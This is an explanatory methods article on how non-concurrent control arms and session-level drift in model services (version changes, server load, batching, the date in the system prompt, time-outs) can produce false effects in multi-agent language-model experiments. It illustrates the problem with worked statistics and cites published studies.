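# Non-concurrent control arms and spurious separations in multi-agent language-model experiments

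## Arms, runs and sessions in experiments on language-model agents

The control in an experiment is the group that does not get the treatment. A control is non-concurrent if its data come from a different time than the treated group's. The term is from clinical trial statistics, but researchers face the same situation when they compare today's runs of a modified AI agent system with last week's runs of the unmodified one. If something else changed during the week, its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the modification.

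Suppose a research group builds a team of eight agents, all copies of one language model, to find the faulty component in a simulated power grid from log files. On Monday the agents attempt the task 50 times, each time from scratch, and find the fault in 20 attempts. The researchers then add a shared memory that every agent can read and write. On Thursday the agents make another 50 attempts, now with the shared memory, and find the fault in 32. The success rate has risen from 40% to 64%, and the group would like to conclude that shared memory helps.

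The notebook may help, but other changes could also explain the difference. The group rents its model from a company, which may have replaced the model or the software around it on Tuesday. The servers may have been busier on Monday, so that more attempts ran out of time. While adding the notebook, the researcher may have fixed a small bug in the code that opens the log files. Any of these could have made Thursday's rate higher than Monday's without the notebook. The group cannot tell from its 100 results whether one of them did, because it made no attempts without the notebook on Thursday.

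### Many agents, one outcome

In this field, an agent is a language model inside a program that lets it work in steps. The model reads a file or calls a tool, sees the result, and decides what to do next. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) sorts such systems into six levels, from a text tool that answers one prompt and remembers nothing to a simulated society. Multi-agent systems are one level below the society. In them, several agents exchange messages, divide a task and often share a memory. In an office, for instance, one agent might handle the legal mail and another the press enquiries, and they would agree on who answers what. The experimenter scores what the group achieves.

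In one of the two scenarios in Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, eight copies of a model discuss how to split a $10 million community grant over five categories. The discussion lasts 30 rounds, and in each round four pairs of agents talk for six turns. This takes 720 model calls for conversation and another 240 for updating the agents' memories. The main result from these 960 calls is a single number, which measures how far the eight agents' answers to a ten-question personality test have moved, on average, since the start.

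Each group of eight agents counts as one observation, because agents that talk to each other influence each other, and one odd message in an early round can affect everything the group does afterwards. Zheng and colleagues also tested agents with the same private instructions and no conversation. The agents that had conversed moved further on the personality test in both scenarios, by about 0.18 of a point per trait. The shift is small, but the case for counting groups rather than agents hardly depends on its size. Eight groups of eight agents are therefore eight observations rather than 64, and the study had between three and eight groups per condition in each scenario.

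### Why identical runs end differently

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Servers process many requests together, and changes in the grouping cause tiny rounding differences that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. Tools and timing also add variation.

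*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between identical passes for single agents that repair software. It ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature through the same 500 tasks ten times each. The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent's output becomes part of its next input, so an early difference in wording can grow into a different plan. In a group, that difference also enters the other agents' input, which presumably increases the divergence.

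Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs, which an average over hundreds of tasks hides. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repetitions of one coding-agent configuration in which the overall score barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some repetitions and failed in others. A multi-agent experiment with one or two scenarios has too few tasks for this variation to average out.

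A success rate from 20 or 50 runs is therefore a rough estimate. If the true rate is 40%, the rate observed in 50 runs will typically miss it by about 7 points, and the rate observed in 20 runs by about 11. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. For Monday's 20 successes in 50 runs, the interval is about 28% to 54%. If the group had stopped at 8 successes in 20 runs, also 40%, it would be 22% to 61%.

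Researchers usually compare two rates by reporting a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. For 20 against 32 successes, it is roughly 0.02. Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as an effect. The false-positive rate is the share of experiments with no real effect that still produce a p-value below the threshold, and the 0.05 threshold is supposed to hold it at 5%.

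Small multi-agent experiments can have too few groups to produce a low p-value. In a side experiment, Zheng and colleagues compared three groups with three, and the lowest p-value they could have obtained was 0.10. Six results can be assigned to two arms of three in only 20 ways, and two of those put the three highest results in one arm and the three lowest in the other.

Rankings from so few runs are also unreliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. They then compared pairings using only three runs from each. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws, depending on which two were compared.

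More runs reduce this kind of error but don't remove any effect of the Tuesday update. The p-value of 0.02 makes chance a poor explanation of the gap between Monday and Thursday, but its calculation assumes that only chance or the notebook could have caused the gap.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | One condition of an experiment, with all its runs | Without the notebook; with the notebook |
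| Run | One complete execution of the agent system, from start to scored outcome; with interacting agents, the whole group's episode | One attempt by the team of eight |
| Session | A stretch of time with roughly constant model service, software and load | Monday; Thursday |
| Concurrent control | Control runs from the same sessions as the treatment runs | Thursday runs without the notebook, which the group does not have |
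| Non-concurrent control | Control runs from an earlier or later session | Monday's 50 runs |
| Separation | A difference between arms large enough to read as an effect | 40% against 64% |
| Spurious separation | A separation that the treatment did not cause | The same gap, if the Tuesday update produced it |
| Drift | Any change in outcomes over time that would have occurred without the treatment | Whatever a team without the notebook would have gained by Thursday |
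| A/A comparison | A comparison of two sets of runs under the same condition | No notebook on Monday against no notebook on Thursday |

Papers use these terms differently. Bjarnason and colleagues call a full pass over 500 tasks a run, while Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, uses the word for one agent's job on one task. Zheng and colleagues use "drift" for the change in an agent's answers during a single run, not for change over calendar time.

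Sessions also lack clear boundaries. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but point out that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can still change at any time, so a researcher can only guess when one session ends and the next begins. Concurrency is a matter of degree for the same reason. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of when image-reading models refuse requests, compares arms that received their prompts as text with arms that received them as images. In all 127 pairs, the two arms started within the same second but did not finish together. The typical pair overlapped for 77% of the time that the two took between them, and the worst pair for 10%.

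An A/A comparison measures how large a difference to expect without any treatment. When Nguyen ran an unchanged coding agent a second time on the same 128 tasks, its solve rate moved by 1.17 points. Two of the three modifications that Nguyen tried on new tasks changed the rate by less than half a point, which is smaller than the difference between the two identical runs. Two sets run in one afternoon show only how much identical runs vary. To also capture changes between Monday and Thursday, an A/A comparison has to include a set from each day.

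### Platform trials

The vocabulary comes from medicine. A platform trial tests several treatments under one protocol, adds new ones as they become available, and compares them all with a shared control group. I-SPY2, a breast-cancer trial that began enrolling patients in 2010, has evaluated more than 20 drugs this way, according to *Borrowing Concurrent Information from Non-Concurrent Control to Enhance Statistical Efficiency*. If a drug joins such a trial in its third year, the control patients from the first two years are non-concurrent for that drug, because they enrolled before anyone could have been assigned to it. By the time the drug joins, standard care may have improved, the mix of patients may have shifted, or the staff may have got better at their work. Lee and Wason (2020) point out in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* that the label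 depends on the comparison, since the same patient can be a concurrent control for one drug and a non-concurrent control for a later one. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, distinguish non-concurrent controls from external controls, who were never part of the trial. In agent research, the equivalent of an external control would be a baseline score copied from somebody else's paper.

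### Why researchers reuse a baseline

The most obvious reason to reuse an old control arm is that a new one takes money and time. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) simulates a town of 100 agents. The plan was 30 runs for each of five conditions, with a rule, fixed in advance, to halve that number if a run was more expensive than expected. Even small experiments can take days. The 30 valid runs in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), five in each of six arms, took from 5 to 8 October. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that the same job cost $0.08 a run through one agent program and $1.86 through another. At the higher price, an arm of 100 runs costs $186, and a new control arm of the same size doubles the bill.

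Reusing one stored control arm saves more runs as the number of modifications grows. Testing ten modifications, each with 50 runs and its own 50 control runs, takes 1,000 runs. If all ten share one stored control arm of 50 runs, the total is 550.

Experimenters often already have baseline runs from an earlier study. To test what a larger model would add to three of their agents, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 156 runs with it and compared them with 156 runs of the smaller model from the study they had finished the day before. Running the smaller model again would have seemed like collecting the same data twice. Adding old control runs to new ones also makes the estimate of the control rate more precise. Clinical statisticians have developed corrections that try to keep this gain while removing the effect of drift over time.

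Researchers often think of good questions only after seeing the first results. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied customer-service agents whose simulated customers wrote in Chinese. One agent's conversations broke down less often when its instructions, tool descriptions and error messages were also in Chinese. Finding out which of the three was responsible requires new arms that translate one at a time. The arms in Chen's comparison were run in different periods, which Chen gives as one reason not to read much into their exact ranking.

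Medical trials sometimes have no alternative to non-concurrent controls. Bofill Roig and colleagues reviewed 37 regulatory guidelines and found 12 that accept external or non-concurrent controls for rare diseases, where patients are scarce. Researchers studying agents can usually do as many new control runs as their budget allows, as long as the company still offers the same model.

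## How a difference in timing becomes a false effect

### The parts of an outcome

The result of one run is, to a first approximation, a sum:

$$Y = \mu + \tau T + S + \varepsilon$$

The baseline $\mu$ is the team's average result without the treatment, over many sessions. $T$ is 1 for a run with the treatment and 0 for a run without it, so $\tau$ is the treatment effect. $S$ is the session effect, which is the same for every run in a session. The run noise $\varepsilon$ accounts for differences between runs of the same arm in the same session. If a run can only succeed or fail, $Y$ is 1 or 0, and its average is a success rate.

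In the power-grid example, all runs without the notebook took place on Monday and all runs with it on Thursday. Subtracting Monday's average from Thursday's removes $\mu$ and leaves

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{Thu}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{Mon}} = \tau + (S_{\text{Thu}} - S_{\text{Mon}}) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{Thu}} - \bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{Mon}})$$

The noise in the last bracket approaches zero as the number of runs grows. The session difference doesn't shrink, because every Thursday run contains the same $S_{\text{Thu}}$. Even with unlimited runs, the group could determine only the sum $\tau + (S_{\text{Thu}} - S_{\text{Mon}})$, not $\tau$ alone. Thursday runs without the notebook would also contain $S_{\text{Thu}}$, so it would cancel in a comparison within that day.

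Mixing old control runs with new ones reduces the bias but does not remove it. If half of the control runs come from Monday and half from Thursday, half of the session difference remains. In *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022) warn of this bias in platform trials.

The sum also requires that a session shift both arms equally, which may not happen. A slow server might hurt the team with the notebook more than the team without it, since reading and writing the notebook takes extra calls. The notebook's effect would then depend on the day.

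### Why larger samples make it worse

Suppose that session effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of $s$. If each arm has $n$ runs, all in one session, the difference between the two success rates has a variance of very nearly

$$2s^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the success rate. The second term is the ordinary sampling variance from run noise, and the usual test for comparing two rates uses only that term.

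Suppose the true success rate is 50%, the notebook does nothing, and $s = 0.07$, so that about two thirds of sessions lie within seven points of the long-run average. With 50 runs per arm, run noise alone gives the difference between arms a standard deviation of 10 points, so a test at the 5% level that allows only for run noise counts a difference above 19.6 points as an effect. Session effects raise the actual standard deviation to 14.1 points, and about 16% of experiments then show a false effect. With 200 runs per arm, about 38% do.

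| Runs per arm | Difference needed for p < 0.05 | Actual standard deviation of the difference | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31.0 points | 18.7 points | 10% |
| 50 | 19.6 points | 14.1 points | 16% |
| 200 | 9.8 points | 11.1 points | 38% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 10.1 points | 67% |

The threshold keeps falling as runs accumulate, which would be correct if noise were the only source of differences. But the actual spread levels off at 9.9 points, the spread of the session differences themselves. More and more of those differences therefore exceed the threshold, and with enough runs nearly every experiment would appear to show an effect, half of them in favour of the notebook and half against. Under these assumptions, an arm from a single session, however many runs it has, can't estimate the long-run success rate more precisely than about 51 runs from 51 different sessions would.

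The false-positive rate depends heavily on $s$. At $s = 0.02$ it would be about 6% with 50 runs per arm and 9% with 200. The value 0.07 is an assumption for the example, but a session effect can occur without an announced change of model. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) reports differences between batches of runs on five model services, none of which had an official new release between batches. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), the average score of one fixed version of GPT-4o varied noticeably between days.

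Including a session effect with $s = 0.07$ raises the p-value of the original Monday–Thursday comparison from about 0.02 to about 0.09.

### Two sessions cannot reveal the session effect

That correction needs a value for $s$, which the experiment does not provide. Estimating how much sessions differ takes at least two sessions under the same condition, but the group has only one session without the notebook, on Monday, and one with it, on Thursday.

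Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that assign whole clusters, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment instead of individual patients. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticise a Thai trial of a therapy for older adults with depression. One hospital offered the therapy and another gave only the usual care, with 41 participants at each. Any difference between the two groups could have come from the therapy or from the hospitals, and adding participants at the same two hospitals would not have shown which. The critics say the design leaves zero degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information) for estimating the variation between clusters, and they want the study relabelled as a quasi-experiment that shows only associations. A commentary on another trial with one cluster per treatment,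 *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, goes further and calls for the paper to be corrected, or retracted and replaced.

In an agent experiment, sessions take the place of hospitals. Adding a session term to a regression does not solve the problem, because the session and the treatment change together. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) explain for neuroscience, in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, that when every cluster belongs to a single condition, the data do not contain enough information to estimate both effects this way. One can instead compare the cluster averages, treating each as one observation.

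That requires more clusters. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of econometric methods, describes a test by Donald and Lang whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus two. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2019) notes that having two clusters in just one of the groups is enough for inferences that allow for shared effects. A second day of control runs would therefore make a test possible, but with only one degree of freedom, the difference would have to be 12.7 times its standard error to reach the 5% level, compared with about twice in a large sample.

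### How a group enlarges or dampens a small change

A seven-point drop in a team's success rate may come from a much smaller change in the model. If a team must get 30 steps right in a row and each succeeds independently with probability 0.98, it completes the task with probability $0.98^{30}$, or 55%. At 0.96 per step, that probability is 29%, so a two-point drop per step lowers the team's success rate by about 25 points. Starting from 0.98, a drop of less than half a point per step is enough to lower it by seven.

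Researchers testing the model directly on single steps would need roughly 17,000 steps in each session to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Checking that the model still answers a few hundred questions as well as before therefore cannot rule out a session effect on the team.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same multiplication to show why long tasks fail. At a 1% error rate per step, a system will typically fail after about 100 steps. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that one error is fatal, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline. An agent that repairs its mistakes will do better, and dependence between steps can raise or lower the true rate.

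However, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake in the 2,518 recorded runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* discusses. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks by hand and judged that agents had got stuck repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop. Those percentages depend on judgments about which steps were correct, and the paper calls these judgments subjective.

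The harm from a bad session may also depend on how the agents are organised. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations and estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately with nobody checking, and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work. If the treatment adds such a checker, the same bad session could hurt the control arm much more than the treatment arm.

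Voting can dampen a change almost completely. Meyerson and colleagues built a system that collects answers at each step until one leads every other by $k$ votes. With a single plausible wrong answer and independent votes, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

For $k = 3$, the fall in accuracy per vote from 0.98 to 0.96 lowers the chance of success over 30 steps from 99.97% to 99.8%. With this kind of error correction, the system completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake.

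Voting can dampen or amplify the effect of a bad session, depending on how accurate the agents are. Suppose nine agents vote independently and the majority decides. If a bad session lowers each agent's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the majority's accuracy falls by about two points, from 99.9% to 98%. If it lowers each agent's accuracy from 60% to 50%, the majority's accuracy falls by 23 points, from 73% to 50%.

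Agents may also make the same mistakes, in which case extra votes add little. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers with a shared failure that changes all their error rates at once, as a bad session would. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how often models from different families err together. For agents that are right 80% of the time, typical correlations would leave 21% to 90% of a single agent's error in place, even with unlimited voters.

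### Agents in one group are not independent observations

The power-grid team has eight agents, and 50 runs therefore involve 400. Counting each agent as an observation would make the experiment look far more precise than it is, for the same reason that runs in one session say less about other sessions than their number suggests. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of $N$ agents that answer correctly, when each is right with probability $p$ and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$ on average:

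$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right)$$

Correlation between agents keeps the variance from falling below $p(1-p)\rho$ however many agents join, whereas without correlation it would fall towards zero. The same formula applies to runs within one session, and the session effect in the earlier example corresponds to a correlation of only 0.02.

The study of cloned agents by Zheng and colleagues shows how the choice of unit changes results. The agents' private instructions, or briefs, came in two versions, and agents talked only with others that had the same one. Besides the arm with briefs and no conversation, there were arms that left out the briefs, or gave each agent the same number of model calls to reason alone. Zheng and colleagues first analysed the change in personality-test answers with each agent as an observation, then repeated the analysis with one average per group. The estimated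 differences were identical, since every group had eight agents, but the p-values were not. Some of the comparisons came out as follows:

| Comparison | Scenario | p-value, counting agents | p-value, counting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation against none, same briefs | Community grant | below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
| Conversation against none, same briefs | Workforce budget | below 0.000001 | 0.0039 |
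| Briefs against none, no conversation | Community grant | 0.014 | 0.125 |
| Briefs and conversation against neither | Workforce budget | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Briefs against none, with conversation | Community grant | 0.004 | 0.0008 |

The main finding survived in both scenarios. Of the ten comparisons in the main analysis, seven had p-values below 0.05 when the unit of analysis was the agent, and five did when it was the group. In the side experiment, which had three groups per arm, switching to groups raised p-values of 0.00000006 and 0.002 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with so few groups. One comparison, in the last row of the table, became stronger because group averages varied less than the spread among agents would suggest.

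The measured correlation between agents in a group was modest, ranging from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, 40 agents carried about as much information as 21 independent ones. Oddly, this highest value came from an arm in which the agents never talked. With five groups, it may well be chance, but it could also reflect something shared by agents queried at around the same time. Low correlations in these data do not justify treating agents as independent observations in other experiments, where a shared plan or file may make them much more strongly correlated.

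Too few independent runs and an unmodelled session effect are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied whether conversations between models narrow in meaning over time in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They divided each conversation into stretches of ten rounds, but correctly calculated the uncertainty for changes within a conversation by run. Most conditions still had only three runs per model, so they could have missed a modest benefit from one of the 13 interventions. Conversely, 200 independent runs in each of two sessions would solve the sample-size problem but leave the session difference in the result.

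Both faults can also occur together. Zheng and colleagues repeated their main comparison on DeepSeek-V3 with three groups per arm and scenario. The logged model identifier differs between the groups that conversed and the groups that did not, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Counting groups correctly does not correct for a possible change of model between the arms. Zheng and colleagues report the mismatch, and their main result comes from another model, which they ran on their own server.

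### Other causes of a false separation

If the notebook did not cause the gap between Monday and Thursday, the cause could have been a session effect, chance, picking the best of many variants, or a fault in how the experiment measures success. Running both arms again in one shared session narrows down the causes. If the gap disappears, a session effect, chance or selection produced it. If it remains, either the notebook works or the measure is faulty.

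Chance differences between identical agents can be large. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested coding agents with and without a simulated user who gives feedback only after a first attempt has failed, so the setup for first attempts was the same in both arms. Even at temperature zero, the success rates of those first attempts differed in 27 of 50 projects, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. *WatchPoint* attributes all of this to variation between runs. The simulated user cannot be the cause, but the comparison separates chance from a session effect only if both arms ran at the same time. A session effect would push most of the changed tasks in the same direction. The second arm did worse in four of the five projects with the largest listed differences, but five projects are too few to show whether there was a session effect.

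More runs can show whether the gap is due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that eight full passes per agent are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement, if passes have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Their formula has no term for sessions. To find a session effect, the group needs A/A comparisons that show whether results differ more between days than within a day. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran each problem five times within one batch job and found that the average pass rates of the five repeats differed by at most 1.4 points, but notes that such checks cannot detect drift over the hours the job takes. The group can't go back to the original Monday, but later comparisons can show how large session effects usually are, and so whether they could explain the gap.

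Selection can produce a false separation without any drift. If the researchers try ten useless notebooks with 50 runs each, the best will on average score about 11 points above its true rate of 50%. Choosing among runs has the same effect, and *SaaS-Bench* notes that an agent with variable results can look strong or weak depending on which run is picked. The discarded variants distinguish selection from a timing artefact. Under selection they scatter on both sides of the control, while a session effect shifts all ten Thursday variants in the same direction from Monday's control. An unlucky set of control runs would also produce that shift, so the pattern is only suggestive until the group has repeated the control on other days. Selection also requires a choice among variants, and a complete list of those tried, as preregistration calls for, shows how many there were.

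A faulty measure, by contrast, repeats its error in every session. The scoring program might count a run as successful whenever the word "fault" appears in the shared notebook. The team with the notebook would then score higher on any day, even in a perfectly concurrent comparison. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work on flaws in agent benchmarks that misestimated performance by 100% in relative terms. Researchers can check for such an error by scoring the stored records again with a second method, such as having a person read the logs. If the gap vanishes, the measure caused it; otherwise the teams really did find the fault more often on Thursday, though rescoring can't show why.

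If a language model scores the runs, it can also change between Monday and Thursday. Rescoring all the stored runs in one sitting, in random order, removes this source of drift without new runs, but it doesn't correct for changes in the agents.

### When drift hides a real effect

Since a session effect can have either sign, it can also cancel a benefit. If the notebook raises the success rate by 15 points and Thursday's overloaded servers lower it by 15, both arms succeed equally often and the group concludes that the notebook is useless. These mistakes are probably harder to catch, because people have little reason to compare the dates of the runs after a null result.

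With 200 runs per arm, success rates near 50% and no session effects, the usual test would miss a true benefit of 15 points in about 15% of experiments. With $s = 0.07$, it would miss the benefit in about 31% and wrongly indicate that the notebook does harm in a further 1%.

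## What changes between two sessions with the same model

The false-positive rates in the last section are based on an assumed standard deviation of seven points between sessions. Whether real sessions differ that much depends on what changes between them and how much each change affects the score. Most measurements come from single model calls or chatbots, and only a few from agents.

### Changes to the model service

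A model provider can change what runs under a model's name by replacing the weights (the numbers learned in training), editing the hidden instructions that precede the user's prompt, or sending some requests to a different variant. Every later run uses the changed service, so the change acts as a session effect.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known early case, in which Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. That result is now mostly of historical interest because it compared two versions of the model, and researchers today can often request a fixed, dated version.

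Chatbot users usually can't choose the exact model version. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imagined reforms, stated their confidence and added a short comment. Three of the services changed during the month.

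On 27 September Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The main sign on screen was a renamed option. The chatbot's comments on the presidential actions became almost three times as long, and its scores for those actions became milder. Its average confidence in the scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less effective and less contested. On 22 September it returned to the January date and its usual answers. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

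The third change affected Claude Opus 5, which gave more neutral judgments on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. At one of its two effort settings, it scored 8% of presidential actions as zero on those five days, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev does not know what caused the change. Vasilyev had singled out the five days only after seeing the data, and so also compared all days before the release with all days from it onwards. In that comparison, 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level. An experiment that ran its control on 21 September and its treatment on 22 September would have confounded the treatment with this change.

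Agent experiments normally call a model through a programming interface, which gives researchers more control over the version than a chat window does, so the chatbot results may overstate how often such changes occur during an experiment. But Cen and colleagues (2025), cited by Vasilyev, also found changes when they tested twelve models nearly every day in the months around the 2024 US election. The answers drifted slowly but also changed in sudden steps, only some of which coincided with known updates.

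*GardenBench* looks for such changes by giving about 100 short tests to 16 models, most of them daily. Some models changed places in the ranking between 17 and 31 August 2026. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that performance varies meaningfully from day to day.

The swaps are weak evidence for that. The two models averaged 73% and 72%, with one attempt each per test. Suppose 20 of the 100 tests are coin tosses for each model and the other 80 always come out the same way. Chance alone would then make the gap between the models vary with a standard deviation of about three points, easily enough to reverse a one-point lead. Two DeepSeek models fluctuated the most, but they took only the text tests, about a third of the total, so chance affects their averages more.

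A trial run provides a slightly better clue. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped a little between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since its release. The change could have caused the dip, but a dip this small in such a noisy test could also be a coincidence.

### Server load and batching

When traffic is heavy, a provider can keep response times down by sending requests to a compressed copy of the model or by shortening prompts. Both can lower answer quality. Since traffic follows working hours, quality might too. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* tested this with one dated version of GPT-4o and a multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, a program asked the question ten times every three hours, 6,930 times in total, and scored each answer from 0 to 1.

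The average score was 0.63. The study used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles, and attributed 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to six cycles with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together, these cycles would move the score by 0.14 from its lowest point to its highest. A researcher could easily mistake a difference of that size for a treatment effect if one arm ran when scores were high and the other when they were low.

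The evidence for the cycles is weaker than these figures suggest. The analysis compared each of nearly 90 frequencies with a threshold that pure noise exceeds 5% of the time. Six frequencies passed, but about four should pass even if the score has no rhythm.

The total spread is also consistent with only small changes over time. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, which alone would give averages of ten a standard deviation of 0.082. The actual figure, calculated from the reported strength of the cycles, was about 0.083. A standard deviation of much more than 0.03 between time points would have made it noticeably larger. The study does not establish a cause for the cycles either. It suggests repeating the test on a locally hosted model, where cycles due to shared server load should disappear.

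Load can also change answers without any decision by the provider, because it affects how requests are grouped, as described earlier. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect of grouping on six open models and four benchmarks, with the models always choosing the most likely token. Changing the group size from 32 to 8 switched a median of 4.2% of test items between right and wrong. This figure counts switches in both directions, so average scores usually changed less.

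### The date in the system prompt

Many open models come with a template that writes the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. An unchanged program therefore sends a different prompt on Thursday than it did on Monday. Zahran and colleagues varied only the date, using 96 test items from each benchmark. When they repeated a date, the models reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date.

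Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items between right and wrong. For two dates drawn from 2024 to 2026, the median was 6.6%. The wording of final answers changed much more often, in 38% to 81% of cases depending on the model. Items that became right largely offset items that became wrong, so accuracy typically differed by only 2.3 points between two dates.

If dates act like random session effects, 2.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation $s$ of about 0.02. The power-grid group's false-positive rate with 50 runs per arm would then be about 6%, compared with the 16% calculated for $s = 0.07$. Accuracy differed by a median of 6.2 points between the most different pair of dates, and by 24 in the worst case, but Zahran and colleagues had added some of these dates because they changed the output so much.

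The cancelling also depends on having many test items, which an experiment with one scenario lacks. If its agents always choose the most likely token and nothing else varies, a new date can change all 50 of Thursday's runs in the same way. If they draw tokens at random, the new date instead changes the odds of success equally for all 50 runs.

Researchers can remove this cause by fixing the date, but few seem to know about it. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards fixes the date by default. Of the 16 papers they checked that had used models with such a template, none reported the date, although 13 named the graphics processor.

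### Time-outs and rate limits

Experimenters often set a time limit and count any unfinished run as a failure. A slower service then lowers the score even if the model reasons as well as before. Suppose the power-grid team's run times are normally distributed, with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is an hour. About 2% of runs would exceed the limit. If every run took 40% longer, about 39% would exceed it.

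A slowdown of that size occurred in *Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of a program that steers a biomedical research agent at 13 points in its work. In one arm the program never intervened, so the agent sent its model the same requests as an agent without the program, and comparing the two was effectively an A/A comparison. On a benchmark of 50 data-analysis tasks, this arm took 40.5% longer than the plain agent (95% interval 18% to 66%), probably because some of its batches had run with a different number of tasks in parallel. Scores did not change measurably. The two-hour limit per task was twice the official one, which may have given the slower runs enough time.

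Tighter limits can make an agent lose all credit for a task. Hou and colleagues scored timed-out tasks as zero. In earlier runs on DNA-sequence questions, five tasks of one type had timed out. In four of them, the agent had found a valid solution within six minutes but kept working until time ran out.

Slow or failed requests can also weaken the treatment. The steering program uses a separate decision model to choose its actions, and it does nothing if a request to that model fails or takes too long. Requests can fail because of a rate limit, the provider's cap on how many requests a customer may send in a given time. On a busy day, the treated agent would get less steering and behave more like the control.

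Some time-outs reflect the experimenter's rules more than the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues count any answer that takes more than five minutes as wrong, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit on 8% of its tests. The delay can also come from the researcher's computer. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, had to repeat three processing steps because a local program for checking timestamps had timed out. After the repeats, all 320 samples in that stage were complete. If Panossian had counted time-outs as failures, the same fault would have changed the results.

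### Agent software, tools and graders

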